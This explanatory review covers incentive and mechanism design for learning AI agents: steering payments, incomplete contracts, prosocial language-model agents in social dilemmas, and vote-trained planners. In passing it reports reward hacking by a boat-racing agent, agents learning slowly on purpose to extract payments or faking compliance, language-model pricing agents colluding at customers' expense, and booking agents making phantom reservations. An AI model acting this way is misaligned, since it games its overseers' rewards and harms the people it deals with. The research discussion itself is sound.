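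*Adaptive Incentive Design with Multi-Agent Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) extends the same idea to games with more steps and more agents. Its designer sets payments, lets the agents learn from them, and then scores the payments by how the agents play afterwards, tracing the effect back through the agents' learning. In one test, an agent gets 10 points for leaving a room, but other agents have to hold the door open by pulling a lever, and each agent who pulls it loses 1 point. With five agents and two needed at the lever, the best possible score is just under 26, which is 30 for the three who leave, minus 2 for pulling the lever and slightly more than 2 in payments. The designer reached this score, and also reached the best score of about 40 with ten agents and five needed at the lever.

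An ordinary reinforcement learner in the designer's place mostly failed, because the agents responded too late for it to connect their response to the payment. Only one of its eight runs succeeded, and that run had the same random seed as the tuning of its settings. Yang and colleagues also report that Baumann's method became numerically unstable in these longer games. But their own method reads the agents' internal parameters, which the agents' owners may not want to reveal. Yang and colleagues suggest that a designer could instead fit a model to each agent's behaviour.

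Another approach is to simulate the whole learning process many times. *The Good Shepherd* (Balaguer, Köster and colleagues, 2022) uses two nested loops. In the inner loop, simulated participants learn to respond to a fixed set of rules. In the outer loop, the program adjusts the rules to improve its score over the participants' entire course of learning, then starts again with new participants. One version treats the participants as black boxes and tries slightly altered rules to see which work better.

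They tested the method on a game about a common fund. Each of four participants receives some money and chooses how much to contribute. The fund grows by a factor of 1.6, and the program divides it with the aim of making the participants as well off as possible on average. If it divided the fund equally, each unit contributed would return only 0.4 to the contributor, so a selfish participant would give nothing. After 5,000 rounds of adjustment, the learned rule produced more welfare among simulated participants than equal shares, random shares, or shares proportional to either the amount each person gave or the fraction of their money they gave.

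Balaguer and colleagues then tried the rule on people, in 236 groups of four playing for real money. In each group, one person started with 1 unit and the others with 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3. Every group played ten rounds under equal division, then ten under each of two other rules. The learned rule again did better than the alternatives. This is some of the most direct evidence that payments tuned on simulated learners can work on humans, but many participants dropped out, and a computer made random moves in their place. The experimenters later removed those moves, which made up 39% of all responses, but the people who stayed had already been reacting to them.

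Mguni, Sison and colleagues (2019), in *Coordinating the Crowd*, wait until the simulated agents have settled before judging a payment scheme. Each trial is slow, so they use Bayesian optimisation, a search method that uses the results so far to pick the most promising scheme to try next. On Braess's network, the search led to a toll on the middle link. On a 13-link part of London's road network, 150 trials led to tolls on three links that spread traffic more evenly and raised the simulated drivers' combined reward. The method works only for games in which a single function rises whenever any agent improves its own position, as in standard traffic models. Learning agents tend to settle in such games, though not in games generally.

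### Agents with an unknown learning rule

A planner that looks ahead has to know how the agents will react. Huang, Thoma and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Steer Markovian Agents under Model Uncertainty*, study a designer who has only a list of possible learning rules, one of which is correct, and a single attempt with the real agents. They also question whether no-regret learning is a good model of people, who tend to give recent experience too much weight. The agents in their model adjust based only on their current behaviour and rewards.

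In one experiment, two agents play a stag hunt for 500 steps and learn either slowly or fast. Huang and colleagues compared payments designed for slow learners, payments designed for fast learners, and payments set by a program that updates its model of the agents as they play.

| Payments designed for | Slow learners: success | Total cost | Fast learners: success | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
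| Slow learners | 99% | 10.6 | 100% | 8.2 |
| Fast learners | 13% | 7.6 | 100% | 5.6 |
| Either, adjusting on the way | 87% | 10.5 | 99% | 6.1 |

*Success means ending within 0.01 of the best result.*

A designer who wrongly assumes the agents learn fast usually fails, while one who wrongly assumes they learn slowly succeeds but overpays by almost half. A designer who adjusts along the way mostly avoids both problems. The total cost is also finite here. The theorem about fixed budgets does not apply, because the agents follow a simple rule and need to be in the right place only at the end of 500 steps.

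In a second experiment, some of the ten agents take advantage of the designer by learning more slowly when payments are high, which may earn them more money. Each agent could be one of three types, which gives 59,049 combinations. These greedy agents behave exactly like ordinary ones when payments are low, so the designer has to offer fairly high payments early on to tell them apart. Choosing such payments deliberately let Huang and colleagues identify the types almost perfectly within 30 steps, whereas random payments took more than 300. However, the designer started with a list of the three types, which would not have included an agent that had found a new way to exploit the payments.

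### What the designer needs

The designer has to observe the agents' actions, but not necessarily everything behind them. In a grid version of the stag hunt, Huang and colleagues trained a designer that saw only the recent movements of two agents controlled by neural networks, and it still led them to the stag. However, the designer must be able to tell whether the agents complied. Otherwise, two hunters could hunt hare, claim to have hunted stag, and collect the payments.

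The designer also needs more money than the final cost suggests. The promise to pay a lone stag hunter 3.1 works because the designer can honor it. While the agents are still learning, the designer has to make that payment repeatedly, and in games with several moves the largest payment can be far greater than anything the agents earn from the game. The common fund is one way to avoid this, because the participants' contributions supply all the money and the designer only needs to control how it is divided.

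Charging agents for harm raises money instead of spending it. *The Problem of Social Cost in Multi-Agent General Reinforcement Learning* (Ng, Yang-Zhao and Cadogan-Cowper, 2025) describes a well-known version, the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, of which the second-price auction is a special case. Each agent reports how much it values every possible outcome. The mechanism picks the outcome with the highest total value and charges each agent the total loss its presence causes the others. An agent does best by reporting honestly. The calculation resembles the difference reward, but here the charge is real money that somebody has to collect. Ng and colleagues point out that an authority does not need to know the right price for harm if it issues a fixed number of tradable permits, because trading can then establish the price. The authority still has to choose the number and enforce the limit.

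Finally, suitable payments can be hard to compute. *Synthesis of Reward Machines for Multi-Agent Equilibrium Design* (Najib and Perelli, 2024) studies a designer who can change only the rewards of a game, and whose payments may depend on what has happened so far. In the paper's example, a robot must carry goods to a depot through a left or a right corridor, and the right one is under maintenance. If the designer pays for every arrival at the depot, the robot has no reason to avoid the right corridor. If the designer pays for entering the left corridor, the robot can earn more by going in and out of it without delivering anything. Paying only for arrivals through the left corridor works, but it requires a record of where the robot has been.

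For larger games, Najib and Perelli ask whether any such scheme can improve the designer's result by more than a given amount while staying within a given limit on payments per step. They consider an optimistic designer, who assumes the agents will choose the equilibrium that is best for the designer, and a pessimistic one, who assumes they will choose the worst. Each version of the question is NP-hard or coNP-hard, which means nobody knows a method that answers it quickly in every large case, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

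This seriously limits finding the best payments from scratch, but it doesn't rule out steering. Once a target is known, a formula gives the payments in Zhang and colleagues' scheme. They also note that, if the designer can give advice, a computer can find the best target in time that grows moderately with the number of possible positions in the game, though that number may be enormous in a game with many moves. The learned designers use payments that work well in the cases they try, without proof that these are the best available.

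### Good and bad targets

The steering theorems don't require the target to be good for the agents. In the proof about coin tosses, the designer wants the two agents to do as badly as they can in equilibrium. Zhang and colleagues note that the same target would be best for the group if there were a third agent who was harmed whenever the other two matched. Balaguer and colleagues trained their program to maximize its own return as one of the players in 12 simple two-player games. It did as well as the best alternative strategy in 11 of them. In the prisoner's dilemma, it did better than all the alternatives by influencing what its opponent learned.

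Steering can also undo cooperation. Suppose the two hunters have learned to hunt stag and get 4 each, and somebody who would profit from their failure promises 0.1 to anyone who hunts hare, plus 1 more if the other hunts stag. A hunter who switches to hare now gets 4.1 instead of 4 if the other stays with stag, and 3.1 instead of 0 if the other has switched too. Both switch, and each ends up with 3.1. The largest promised payment is 1.1, compared with the 3.1 it took to get them to hunt stag.

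## The case that rules alone are not enough

A designer who rewards an action has to describe it in advance and check whether the agent took it. The second camp argues that one of these steps is often impossible, so agents must also care about others.

### Incomplete contracts

Economists know this problem from contracts between people. A complete contract would fix the reward for every action in every situation. An incomplete contract treats some situations alike even though they call for different actions. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, give the example of a promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. It looks complete, but neither side wants it to apply if a hurricane wipes out the crop or the peas are rotten. People leave such gaps because they cannot foresee everything, and because some clauses would cost too much to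 write or depend on facts a court can't verify. They leave other gaps on purpose, expecting to renegotiate or let a judge decide once more is known.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that the rewards given to AI systems have gaps for much the same reasons, and they call such errors in rewards "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". For example, when OpenAI rewarded a program for points in a boat-racing game, the program learned to go in circles hitting the targets that gave points and never finished the race.

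Stronger incentives can make the gaps worse. If a school pays teachers by their pupils' test scores, the teachers spend more time on test practice and less on skills that no test measures, so a fixed salary may work better. Similarly, a designer can easily reward a self-driving car for arriving quickly but not for letting other drivers merge, and may have to weaken that reward to get the car to let anyone merge.

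People cope with incomplete contracts because law and custom fill the gaps. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes will knock over a vase in its path. A human mover with an equally narrow contract will walk around the vase, because breaking it could lead to a claim for damages, a bad reputation or guilt. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield want AI systems to learn to predict which actions a community would condemn, and to count that against those actions. They reject building in a fixed set of values, because the right answer changes with the circumstances. If the boxes hold urgent medical supplies, the vase may not matter.

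### The cooperation gap

In *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough*, Huang, Tharas and colleagues (2026) turn the idea of incomplete contracts into a theorem about groups of agents. (They are not the Huang and colleagues who studied steering under uncertainty.) They start with a list of possible states of the world, each with a probability, and sort the states into cells. A designer can use fines, bonuses, bans or advice, and these rules can depend on which cell has occurred but not on which state within it.

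A cell is "incontractible" if no single combination of actions is best in all its states. Suppose a court can't tell a mild storm from a dangerous one. Delivering the peas is best in a mild storm and waiting is best in a dangerous one, so a rule requiring either action is sometimes wrong.

Such a cell need not cause a loss. If the farmer and the buyer both prefer to wait in a dangerous storm and to deliver in a mild one, they don't need a rule. A loss occurs when self-interest leads agents away from the best outcome and the rules can't correct this. Huang and colleagues therefore assume that, under every mechanism the designer may use, there is a positive probability of a state in which no best outcome is an equilibrium. From this they prove that every allowed mechanism yields less expected welfare than the best possible, even if the agents always settle on the best equilibrium available.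 They call this shortfall the cooperation gap.

The proof is that selfish agents end up below the best possible total in the problem states and can at most match it in all other states, so their average is below the best possible average.

Their remedy is to change the agents. A prosocial agent gives weight to others' welfare as well as its own, and here it maximises

*Vᵢ* = *uᵢ* + *λW*,

where *uᵢ* is its own payoff, *W* is the sum of everyone's payoffs and *λ* measures how prosocial it is. A selfish agent has *λ* = 0. With two agents, a *λ* of 2 means that each values the other's payoff at two thirds of its own. Such an agent will give up 1 only if the other gains at least 1.5, so it does not simply hand over money.

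### Two firms with hidden effort

Huang and colleagues illustrate the gap with two firms whose AI agents build software together. Each firm can contribute or free-ride, and a firm that contributes can work hard or slack. A contract can require a firm to contribute, but nobody can verify how hard it works. The numbers below are calculated with the payoff formula from their experiments, using starting values chosen to give whole numbers.

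| A contributing firm's payoff | Other firm works hard | Other firm slacks |
|---|---|---|
| Works hard | 22 | 19 |
| Slacks | 24 | 18 |

Without a contract, a firm that free-rides on a hard-working partner gets 28 and leaves the partner with 4. Both firms therefore free-ride, and each gets 10. A contract that forces both to contribute prevents free-riding. The best total is then 44, when both firms work hard and get 22 each, but either could get 24 by slacking. A fine for slacking can't help, because a slacking firm's record looks exactly like a hard-working firm's.

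Prosocial agents solve this. A firm that slacks while its partner works hard gains 2 but lowers the total from 44 to 43, so an agent with a *λ* of at least 2 has no reason to slack.

However, the contract alone produces most of the gain. It raises the total from 20 to 43, in an equilibrium where one firm works hard and the other slacks, and prosocial agents add only 1 more. The firms may do worse if they can't settle who will slack. In the equilibrium where each works hard with probability one third, the expected total is 40.

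### How much the theorem establishes

The theorem assumes that some states have no efficient equilibrium under any allowed mechanism, which is very close to its conclusion that some welfare is always lost. The argument therefore depends on how often the assumption holds. The abstract of *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough* claims that "no realistic mechanism" can remove the loss, and the version in the ICML conference listing says "no common mechanism", but neither adjective is part of the theorem.

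Huang and colleagues' appendices give two conditions that make the assumption true in social dilemmas where defecting always pays. In the first, an agent can defect without changing anything the designer can prove. Any reward or fine is then the same whether the agent cooperates or defects, so it doesn't affect the choice. In the second, the designer's incentives are too small to outweigh the gain from defecting, as any worth less than 2 would be in the earlier prisoner's dilemma.

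Both conditions are plausible, but neither always holds. Huang and colleagues exclude settings where the rules can specify everything and settings that allow unlimited payments tied to the right outcome. The second exclusion matters for the two firms. If a court can verify their joint profit, a contract can fine each firm 3 whenever the total falls below 44. A firm that slacks then gets 21 instead of 24, so both firms work hard even though nobody can see their effort. Hidden effort causes an unavoidable loss only if the result is also hidden or the possible fines are too small.

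The example of the two firms also shows that the proof does not use incontractible cells. Both firms working hard is the best outcome throughout, so hidden effort does not create an incontractible cell under the paper's definition. The theorem still covers this case because its assumption concerns only equilibria.

In 1999, Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole raised a more general objection to the theory of incomplete contracts. People who can't describe future events may still be able to forecast the payoffs. If they can also commit not to renegotiate, then under some further conditions they can write the contract in terms of payoffs and lose nothing. Other economists doubt that real people can calculate and commit this well.

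Huang and colleagues also prove that the loss can't shrink to zero as the designer tries better mechanisms. It is always at least

*p*_min × *γ*,

where *p*_min is the probability of the least likely state and *γ* is the smallest amount by which any inferior outcome falls short of the best one in its state. For the two firms there is only one state and the smallest shortfall is 1, so the guaranteed loss is 1 out of 44, or about 2%. With a thousand equally likely states and the same smallest shortfall, it would be 0.001. The real loss could be much larger, but the guarantee becomes weaker as the world becomes more complicated, which is when incomplete rules should matter most.

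This remedy works only if prosocial agents know which state they are in, even though the rules can't use that information, and have a high enough *λ*. Apt and Schäfer (2011), in *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games*, study the smallest *λ* that makes a best outcome an equilibrium. It is 2 for the two firms. It is infinite for some games with a continuous range of choices, such as the tragedy of the commons, in which people overuse a shared resource. At the best level of use, the group's total is at its peak, so taking slightly more hardly changes it but brings a noticeable private gain. Any finite *λ* therefore leaves some overuse, although a higher *λ* leaves less. Huang and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming a finite number of actions.

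Caring about the total also does not help agents who expect each other not to cooperate. In the stag hunt from the previous section, two hunters who both hunt hare get 6 in total. If one switches to stag alone, the total falls to 3, so even a perfectly prosocial hunter stays with hare. Payments could still get these hunters to switch to stag. Huang and colleagues exclude such games by requiring that cooperation raise the total whatever the others do.

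### Tests on language models

Huang and colleagues tested five language models: GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 Mini, GPT-4o, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemma 4 31B. In the first set of experiments, two copies of a model played a single round of a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt, presented as a story about a decision such as whether to tighten AI safeguards. The prompt listed all the payoffs. Each game had 30 stories, with five repetitions in each condition and 27,000 plays in all.

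In one version of each game, the players also chose a hidden level of effort. Some pairs first negotiated an agreement, which could not mention effort. The agreement was either left unenforced or turned into a program that enforced it. The experimenters told some models to maximise their own payoff and others to maximise the group's, and gave the rest no such instruction. The table shows how often the two players reached the highest possible total payoff in the games with hidden effort, averaged over the five models.

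| Game and agreement | Selfish instruction | No instruction | Group instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma, none | 0.0% | 9.2% | 99.5% |
| Prisoner's dilemma, unenforced | 10.4% | 88.7% | 100.0% |
| Prisoner's dilemma, enforced | 38.9% | 87.3% | 99.9% |
| Stag hunt, none | 15.1% | 28.1% | 100.0% |
| Stag hunt, unenforced | 16.7% | 94.4% | 99.5% |
| Stag hunt, enforced | 32.1% | 82.4% | 97.7% |

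When agreements were enforced but effort could be hidden, models given the group instruction scored about 60 percentage points higher than the selfish ones in the prisoner's dilemma, and the gap was larger in the stag hunt. In the versions without hidden effort, the difference fell to 16 points, which could be chance. This fits the theory that rules fail where they can't be enforced, as with hidden effort.

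But the measure exaggerates the loss, since it counts a total of 43 out of 44 as a complete failure. Selfish models with enforced agreements earned 63% of the payoff that prosocial models earned with no agreement in the prisoner's dilemma, and 87% in the stag hunt. The near-perfect scores in the last column are also unsurprising, because a model that is given all the payoffs and told to maximise the total only has to find the largest sum.

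The results in the middle column are harder to reconcile with the paper's conclusion. When players were not told whose payoff to maximise, an unenforced agreement raised success in the prisoner's dilemma from 9% to 89%. Huang and colleagues had estimated each model's *λ* from its play in simpler games without agreements. GPT-4o's was at least about 4, but the other four models' were at or near zero, and the paper concludes that those four would not close the gap without intervention. Yet after an agreement they usually chose high effort, though nobody had promised it and nobody could check. The sample prompt told players to honour their commitment, so this may have been obedience rather than concern for the other player. Either way, *λ* measured without agreements poorly predicted how the models behaved after making one.

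The second set of experiments used a shared lake with 100 tons of fish. Five agents fished for up to twelve months, and the remaining stock doubled every month, up to 100 tons. If each agent took 10 tons a month, they could catch 600 tons in a year without depleting the lake. Averaged over all types of agreement, replacing five selfish agents with five prosocial ones raised the total catch by about 120 tons and kept the lake productive for about four months longer. Unenforced agreements increased the catch by about 32 tons, but enforced ones reduced it by about 28 tons.

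The enforced agreements failed because the agents were bad at writing rules, not because of incompleteness. A simple limit of 10 tons each would have been nearly ideal, but the agents set limits that were far too low and then rarely changed them. They renegotiated in only 12% of the rounds in which an agreement was clearly wasteful.

In another version, the stock grew by a random factor of either 1.5 or 2.5, and prosocial agents still caught about 109 tons more than selfish ones. Huang and colleagues treat the random growth as something a contract can't cover. But the agents didn't know the growth rate in advance either, and a rule could have based the limit on the current stock, which everyone could see. So the experiment doesn't isolate the situation in the theorem, where agents know something that the rules can't use.

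### Prosocial agents among selfish ones

Huang and colleagues acknowledge that selfish agents can exploit prosocial ones, and that a single defector can cause a collapse. Suppose, in the two-firm example, that there is no contract and only one firm has an agent with a *λ* of 2. That agent keeps working hard even if its partner free-rides, because its work raises the total from 20 to 32. Its owner gets 4 and the other firm gets 28.

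Each owner therefore wants the other firm's agent to be prosocial and its own to be selfish. If both owners reason this way, each gets 10 instead of 22, so choosing how prosocial to make an agent is itself a prisoner's dilemma. A contract that forces both firms to contribute limits the damage, since the prosocial firm then gets 19 and the selfish one 24. This is a reason to use rules even among agents that care about others.

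Huang and colleagues suggest that agents could inspect each other's code and cooperate only with those they can verify as prosocial. In their experiments, prosociality is a line in the prompt, which would be fairly easy to check if the other agent shows the prompt it really uses. They also suggest training prosociality into a model's parameters. That would make it harder to remove, but other agents would have no single line to check.

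In traffic, prosocial agents can do harm even when no one exploits them. Partial altruism raised the total travel time in the earlier road-permit example, and Brown showed that the possible harm grows with how steeply delays rise. *On Linear Congestion Games with Altruistic Social Context* (2013) describes an earlier result that, with very many drivers who each have a negligible effect, the price of anarchy falls as the drivers become more altruistic. But Caragiannis and colleagues found in 2010 that altruism can be harmful when the number of drivers is limited. One possible reason, as with difference rewards, is that an improvement may require several drivers to switch at once.

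Huang and colleagues reply that these games aren't social dilemmas, because no action is always the cooperative one. Taking road B helps the group when few others are on it and hurts when many are. This reply keeps their theorem intact but limits where it applies, since many shared resources work like roads. For those resources, a designer who wants to rely on altruism needs conditions like Hill and Brown's on the shape of the network and the routes open to each driver.

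### Agents trained as if alone

In *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) trace the problem to how developers train AI systems. Developers usually train a system on fixed data and test it on fixed tasks, as if the rest of the world would not react to it. In the standard model of a single learner, the chance of each next state depends only on the current state and the learner's action. After deployment, people, institutions and other programs adapt to the learner's general way of behaving, which changes those chances.

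Trivedi and colleagues open with an example set in 2027. Competing AI booking systems make phantom restaurant reservations so that their own users always get a table, and the restaurants' systems respond by overbooking. Every program works as intended, but the restaurants have empty tables while hundreds of people cannot eat. They call such optimisation self-undermining, because the more aggressively a system exploits a pattern, the more reason others have to change that pattern.

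Trivedi and colleagues argue that training the system to predict these reactions would not be enough, because a new system creates situations with no precedent in the data, people also react to the predictions, and the number of possible combinations soon becomes unmanageable. They add that even perfect predictions would not give a developer the right to impose an outcome on everyone else.

Trivedi and colleagues say that a system can match its specification perfectly, values included, and still make things worse among others that adapt. This supports the view that fixed rules fall short, but the remedy differs from that of Huang and colleagues' theorem. Instead of a prosocial term in each agent's reward, Trivedi and colleagues want developers to test systems against opponents that learn, design institutions that change along with the agents, and preserve people's ability to make their own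 decisions.

Trivedi and colleagues present no new experiments in their position paper. They claim that such systems are "unlikely" to cooperate, but don't estimate how unlikely. They cite studies in which language-model pricing agents coordinated on prices above the competitive level, at their customers' expense. These results fit the paper's claim only because it defines cooperation as the process by which a whole society finds good equilibria and avoids harmful ones.

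### How prosocial, and towards whom

The pricing example also shows why it matters whose payoffs count in *W*. If *W* includes only the sellers, prosocial sellers will keep prices high for each other's sake, and raising *λ* makes the cartel more stable. In the lake experiments, the experimenters' prompt defined the group as the five agents that fished, so anyone who ate the fish or lived by the lake had no weight.

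Judging outcomes by the sum of all agents' payoffs is also a choice. Huang and colleagues note that it can produce unfair outcomes, and that they avoided this problem by using games in which the outcome with the highest total is also fair and best for each player. In the earlier bar experiment, the outcome with the highest total left most of the agents with almost nothing. Sufficiently prosocial agents would accept that outcome even if the people they acted for would not.

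The level of *λ* is another source of conflict. A firm that pays for an agent may want it to put the firm first, while everyone who deals with the firm would gain from a higher *λ*. Huang and colleagues describe *λ* as a design parameter and say that designers can compute the minimum needed for a given game. To do that, someone must first decide whose welfare counts. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out that any coherent welfare function requires a collective judgement about values, which will conflict with some people's own values.

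## The case that those who live under the rules should choose them

The third camp holds that a designer should not make that collective judgement for everyone else. Its supporters give two independent reasons, one about rights and one about knowledge.

### Rights and local knowledge

The argument from legitimacy is that people are owed a say in rules that bind them. Whoever sets a toll decides who pays, who travels faster and who gets the revenue, and most commuters cannot avoid the consequences. On this view, an authority wrongs commuters by not consulting them, even if it sets the toll they would have chosen. Trivedi and colleagues object to imposing outcomes, however well predicted, for the same reason. The argument doesn't depend on how good the result is, so better data can't refute it.

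The argument from knowledge is that people who live under the rules can write better ones. People who use a canal every day know which stretch silts up first and which neighbours take too much water, so they can write rules that suit it. Researchers can test this claim, and it becomes weaker as planners get better information.

The best-known evidence comes from the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who studied communities that share resources such as irrigation systems and forests. In her 1990 book, *Governing the commons*, she objects to treating every shared resource as a prisoner's dilemma and compares groups that solve the problem with groups that don't. In her Nobel lecture, *Beyond Markets and States* (Ostrom, 2009), she cites large studies of irrigation in Nepal and of forests around the world that challenge the presumption that governments always manage resources better than users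 do. She also reports that people in experiments overharvest less if they can talk to each other, although standard game theory predicts that unenforced promises make no difference.

A 2004 summary that Ostrom co-wrote, *Design principles derived from studies of long-enduring institutions for governing sustainable resources*, lists what lasting arrangements have in common. Most of the people affected by the rules can take part in changing them. The amount each person may take depends on local conditions and on the labour, materials or money that the rules require. According to the Ostrom Workshop's *Ostrom Design Principles*, failed arrangements usually lack these features. Many developing countries took the opposite approach in the 1950s and 1960s by nationalising land and water. The limits that users had set lost their legal standing, but the governments lacked the money and staff to monitor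 the resources.

This evidence shows that governments don't always do better than users, but it doesn't show that users always do better. Groups whose members trust each other may be more likely both to write their own rules and to look after the resource, so their success may not be due entirely to the rules. Participants can also write bad rules, as the language models fishing in the shared lake did when they set their limits far too low. Ostrom's successful communities had years or generations to correct such mistakes.

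### A planner trained to win votes

Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022), in *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, trained a program to win the participants' votes. The game is the common fund from *The Good Shepherd*, where the researchers chose the planner's goal themselves. It again has four players, ten rounds and a fund that grows by a factor of 1.6. In every round, one player receives 10 coins and the other three each receive 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 coins, an amount that is the same for all three and depends on the group.

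The planner's rule had three main rivals. Equal sharing gives everyone a quarter of the fund. Sharing by coins, which the researchers call "libertarian", gives each player 1.6 times what they put in. Sharing by fraction, or "liberal egalitarian", pays players in proportion to the fraction of their own coins they contribute, so a player who gives 2 coins out of 4 receives as much as one who gives 5 out of 10.

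Training a program on live players would have been slow and expensive, so Koster and colleagues built simulated ones. They used about 4,000 datasets from pilot games to train neural networks that predicted a person's next contribution from what all four players had, gave and received. The simulated players voted by comparing their total payouts under two rules, relative to the coins they started each round with. For example, a player who started each round with 4 coins and received 4 more over the whole game under one rule than under the other would vote for it about 80% of the time.

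The planner was another neural network. It used what each player had and gave in the current round to divide the fund into four shares. Over many simulated games, training adjusted the network to win more votes against a rival rule, sharing by fraction. The researchers had picked this rule through a tournament among rules that mixed the three principles. They then tested the planner on people, used the new data to improve the simulated players, and repeated the process.

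The resulting rule broadly shared by fraction, but it returned almost nothing to players who gave less than about half their coins.

### One round under each rule

Suppose one player has 10 coins and the other three have 4 each. The rich player and two of the others give everything, while the last gives 1 coin. The fund receives 19 coins and grows to 30.4. The last column of the table shows a simplified version of the learned rule, which pays nothing to anyone who gives less than half of their coins and divides the fund among the rest in proportion to the fraction of their coins each gave.

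| Player | Gives | Equal sharing | By coins | By fraction | Learned-style |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has 10 | 10 | 7.6 | 16.0 | 9.4 | 10.1 |
| Has 4 (two players) | 4 | 7.6 | 6.4 | 9.4 | 10.1 |
| Has 4 | 1 | 10.6 | 4.6 | 5.3 | 3.0 |

*Coins each player holds at the end of the round, including any kept.*

Under equal sharing, the player who gave the least ends up with the most coins. Sharing by coins removes the incentive to hold back, since every coin contributed returns 1.6, but it preserves the original inequality. Sharing by fraction gives the three full contributors equal payouts, which leaves the rich player with less than the 10 coins she could have kept. The learned-style rule divides the low contributor's payout among the others, which lifts the rich player just above 10.

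The low contributor would have done much better by giving all 4 coins, because everyone would then have received 8.8. But 8.8 is again less than the 10 coins the rich player could have kept. If everyone gives everything and the planner shares by fraction, each player gets 0.4 times the group's total coins, which exceeds 10 only if the other three have more than 5 coins each. This fits an earlier experiment by Koster and colleagues, in which the rich player contributed less under sharing by fraction when the others were poorer.

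### How people voted

In the main experiment, 2,508 people played ten rounds under the learned rule and ten under one of the three rivals, in varying order. Nobody explained the rules to them. They then voted for the rule they wanted to play again for more money. In two further experiments, the rivals were a rule trained on simulated players who maximised only their own earnings, and human referees.

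| Rival | Votes for the learned rule |
|---|---|
| Equal sharing | 66.2% |
| Sharing by coins | 60.8% |
| Sharing by fraction | 54.5% |
| Rule trained on "rational" players | 57.2% |
| Human referees | 62.4% |

The learned rule's narrow win over sharing by fraction came mostly from groups in which everyone had 10 coins, where the rule got 64.5% of the votes. The preprint *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022) breaks down the votes by how many coins the three poorer players had. The learned rule got 51.8% when they had 4 coins each and lost with 43.5% when they had 2. Across all the groups with unequal coins, it got about 51%, close to a tie. So where inequality was greatest, sharing by fraction, a principle philosophers had already worked out, did at least as well as the learned rule.

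The result against the "rational" rule supports the argument from knowledge. That rule paid mainly the three poorer players, who had three of the four votes. But the rich player soon stopped contributing, which left less for everyone, including the majority it was meant to please. Data on people's actual behavior helped the other planner avoid this mistake. When all four players had 10 coins, voters showed no clear preference between the two rules.

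The human referees had all played the game before. They trained for up to an hour and earned £2 for every vote they won. They were less willing than the program to give the rich player a low payout, and they gave poorer players too little credit for contributing most of what they had.

### Starting from a random rule

Koster and colleagues had to choose a rival rule to train their planner against. *HCMD-zero* (Balaguer, Köster and colleagues, 2022) removed this choice by starting with a random rule. In each cycle, groups of four played two games under the same rule and voted for the game they preferred, so the votes could only reflect differences in how the games happened to go. The program learned from the accumulated data how people contributed and which kinds of game they voted for. It then trained a new version of the rule by running it against copies of itself in simulated elections,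 and the next groups played under that version.

After seven cycles and 1,656 participants, the program had arrived at a rule much like the earlier one, but the penalty for contributing little had grown. When the other players had 8 coins each and gave 2, and the rich player gave nothing, the fourth version paid the rich player about 17% of the fund and the seventh paid 6.1%. People also changed their behaviour as the rule changed, so simulated players built from early cycles predicted later groups less well. This is a reason to keep collecting data as the rule develops.

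The evidence that each version improved on the last comes from simulated voters. Only the final version was tested against a rival with real voters, and it won 54.3% of the votes against sharing by fraction. A lead of that size would arise by chance nearly 6% of the time if people had no preference, so the result just misses the usual 5% standard. In *Deep mechanism design*, a review by several of the same researchers, Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues (2025) say the rule was more popular than strong rivals, a stronger claim than the data support. Balaguer and colleagues warn that their method suits only situations in which people can safely live under unfinished rules.

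### Voting on the goal

In both experiments, people voted on rules they had tried. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, propose a framework called Social Environment Design, in which people vote on the planner's goal instead. (They are not the Zhang and colleagues who proved the steering theorems.) Participants first report which welfare function they favour. The planner then looks for rules that score well on the winning function, the participants live under those rules for a while, and they vote again. The framework can limit how far the planner may change the rules in one round.

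Their example is a simulated orchard in which apples stop growing back if the agents pick an area bare. The planner taxes the apples that agents collect, at a separate rate for each of three income brackets, and returns the revenue in equal shares. Its goal is

*η* × (total apples) + (1 − *η*) × (apples of the agent with fewest),

where *η* lies between 0 and 1. An *η* of 1 makes the planner care only about output, and an *η* of 0 makes it care only about the worst-off agent. In the example nobody casts a ballot, because the program sets *η* to the agents' average selfishness. Zhang and colleagues published the code but no results, so whether voting on goals leads to rules that people like is still untested.

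Voting on goals is a sensible division of labor if people know what they want but not which tax rates would achieve it. However, voters may not foresee what a goal will mean in practice, and the choice of welfare function can change a tax policy a great deal. Koster's participants, by contrast, had felt the effects of each rule before they chose.

### Majorities, and whoever sets up the vote

A planner that maximises votes can please most people at the expense of a few. Koster and colleagues acknowledge this danger but consider it less serious in their game, where the disadvantaged players are the majority. The rich player could also protect herself by refusing to contribute, but a minority with nothing to withhold could not. Koster and colleagues suggest adding safeguards for minorities to the planner's goal, much as laws protect them in a democracy, and Zhang and colleagues point out that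 a vote on goals need not use majority rule. Someone would still have to choose the safeguards or the voting rule.

The researchers in these experiments had much of this power. Koster and colleagues recruited people in Britain and the United States through crowdsourcing sites, counted every vote equally and decided which rules would compete. They also chose simulated voters who cared only about their own payouts. This was a fair approximation, since the strongest predictor of a real person's vote was which rule they expected to personally earn more from. But that also means the votes mostly measured self-interest rather than a considered view of what is fair.

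Tacchetti and colleagues suggest selecting the affected groups with care, or drawing representatives by lot. The Democratic AI preprint presents the researchers' choice of rival rules as a safeguard, because it keeps people in control of what the program can propose. The objection is to this same power. Koster and colleagues also reject "AI government" and want elected representatives to decide whether to adopt anything the program designs.

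### What the voting theorems rule out

Suppose a town has to spend its toll revenue on refunds, buses or a wider road, and three equal-sized groups of residents rank the options differently.

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | Refunds | Buses | Road |
| Centre | Buses | Road | Refunds |
| South | Road | Refunds | Buses |

Two groups out of three prefer refunds to buses, two prefer buses to the road, and two prefer the road to refunds. No option beats both of the others in a majority vote, so the order of the votes decides the result. A mayor who wants refunds can hold the first vote between buses and the road, which buses will win, and then a second between buses and refunds, which refunds will win.

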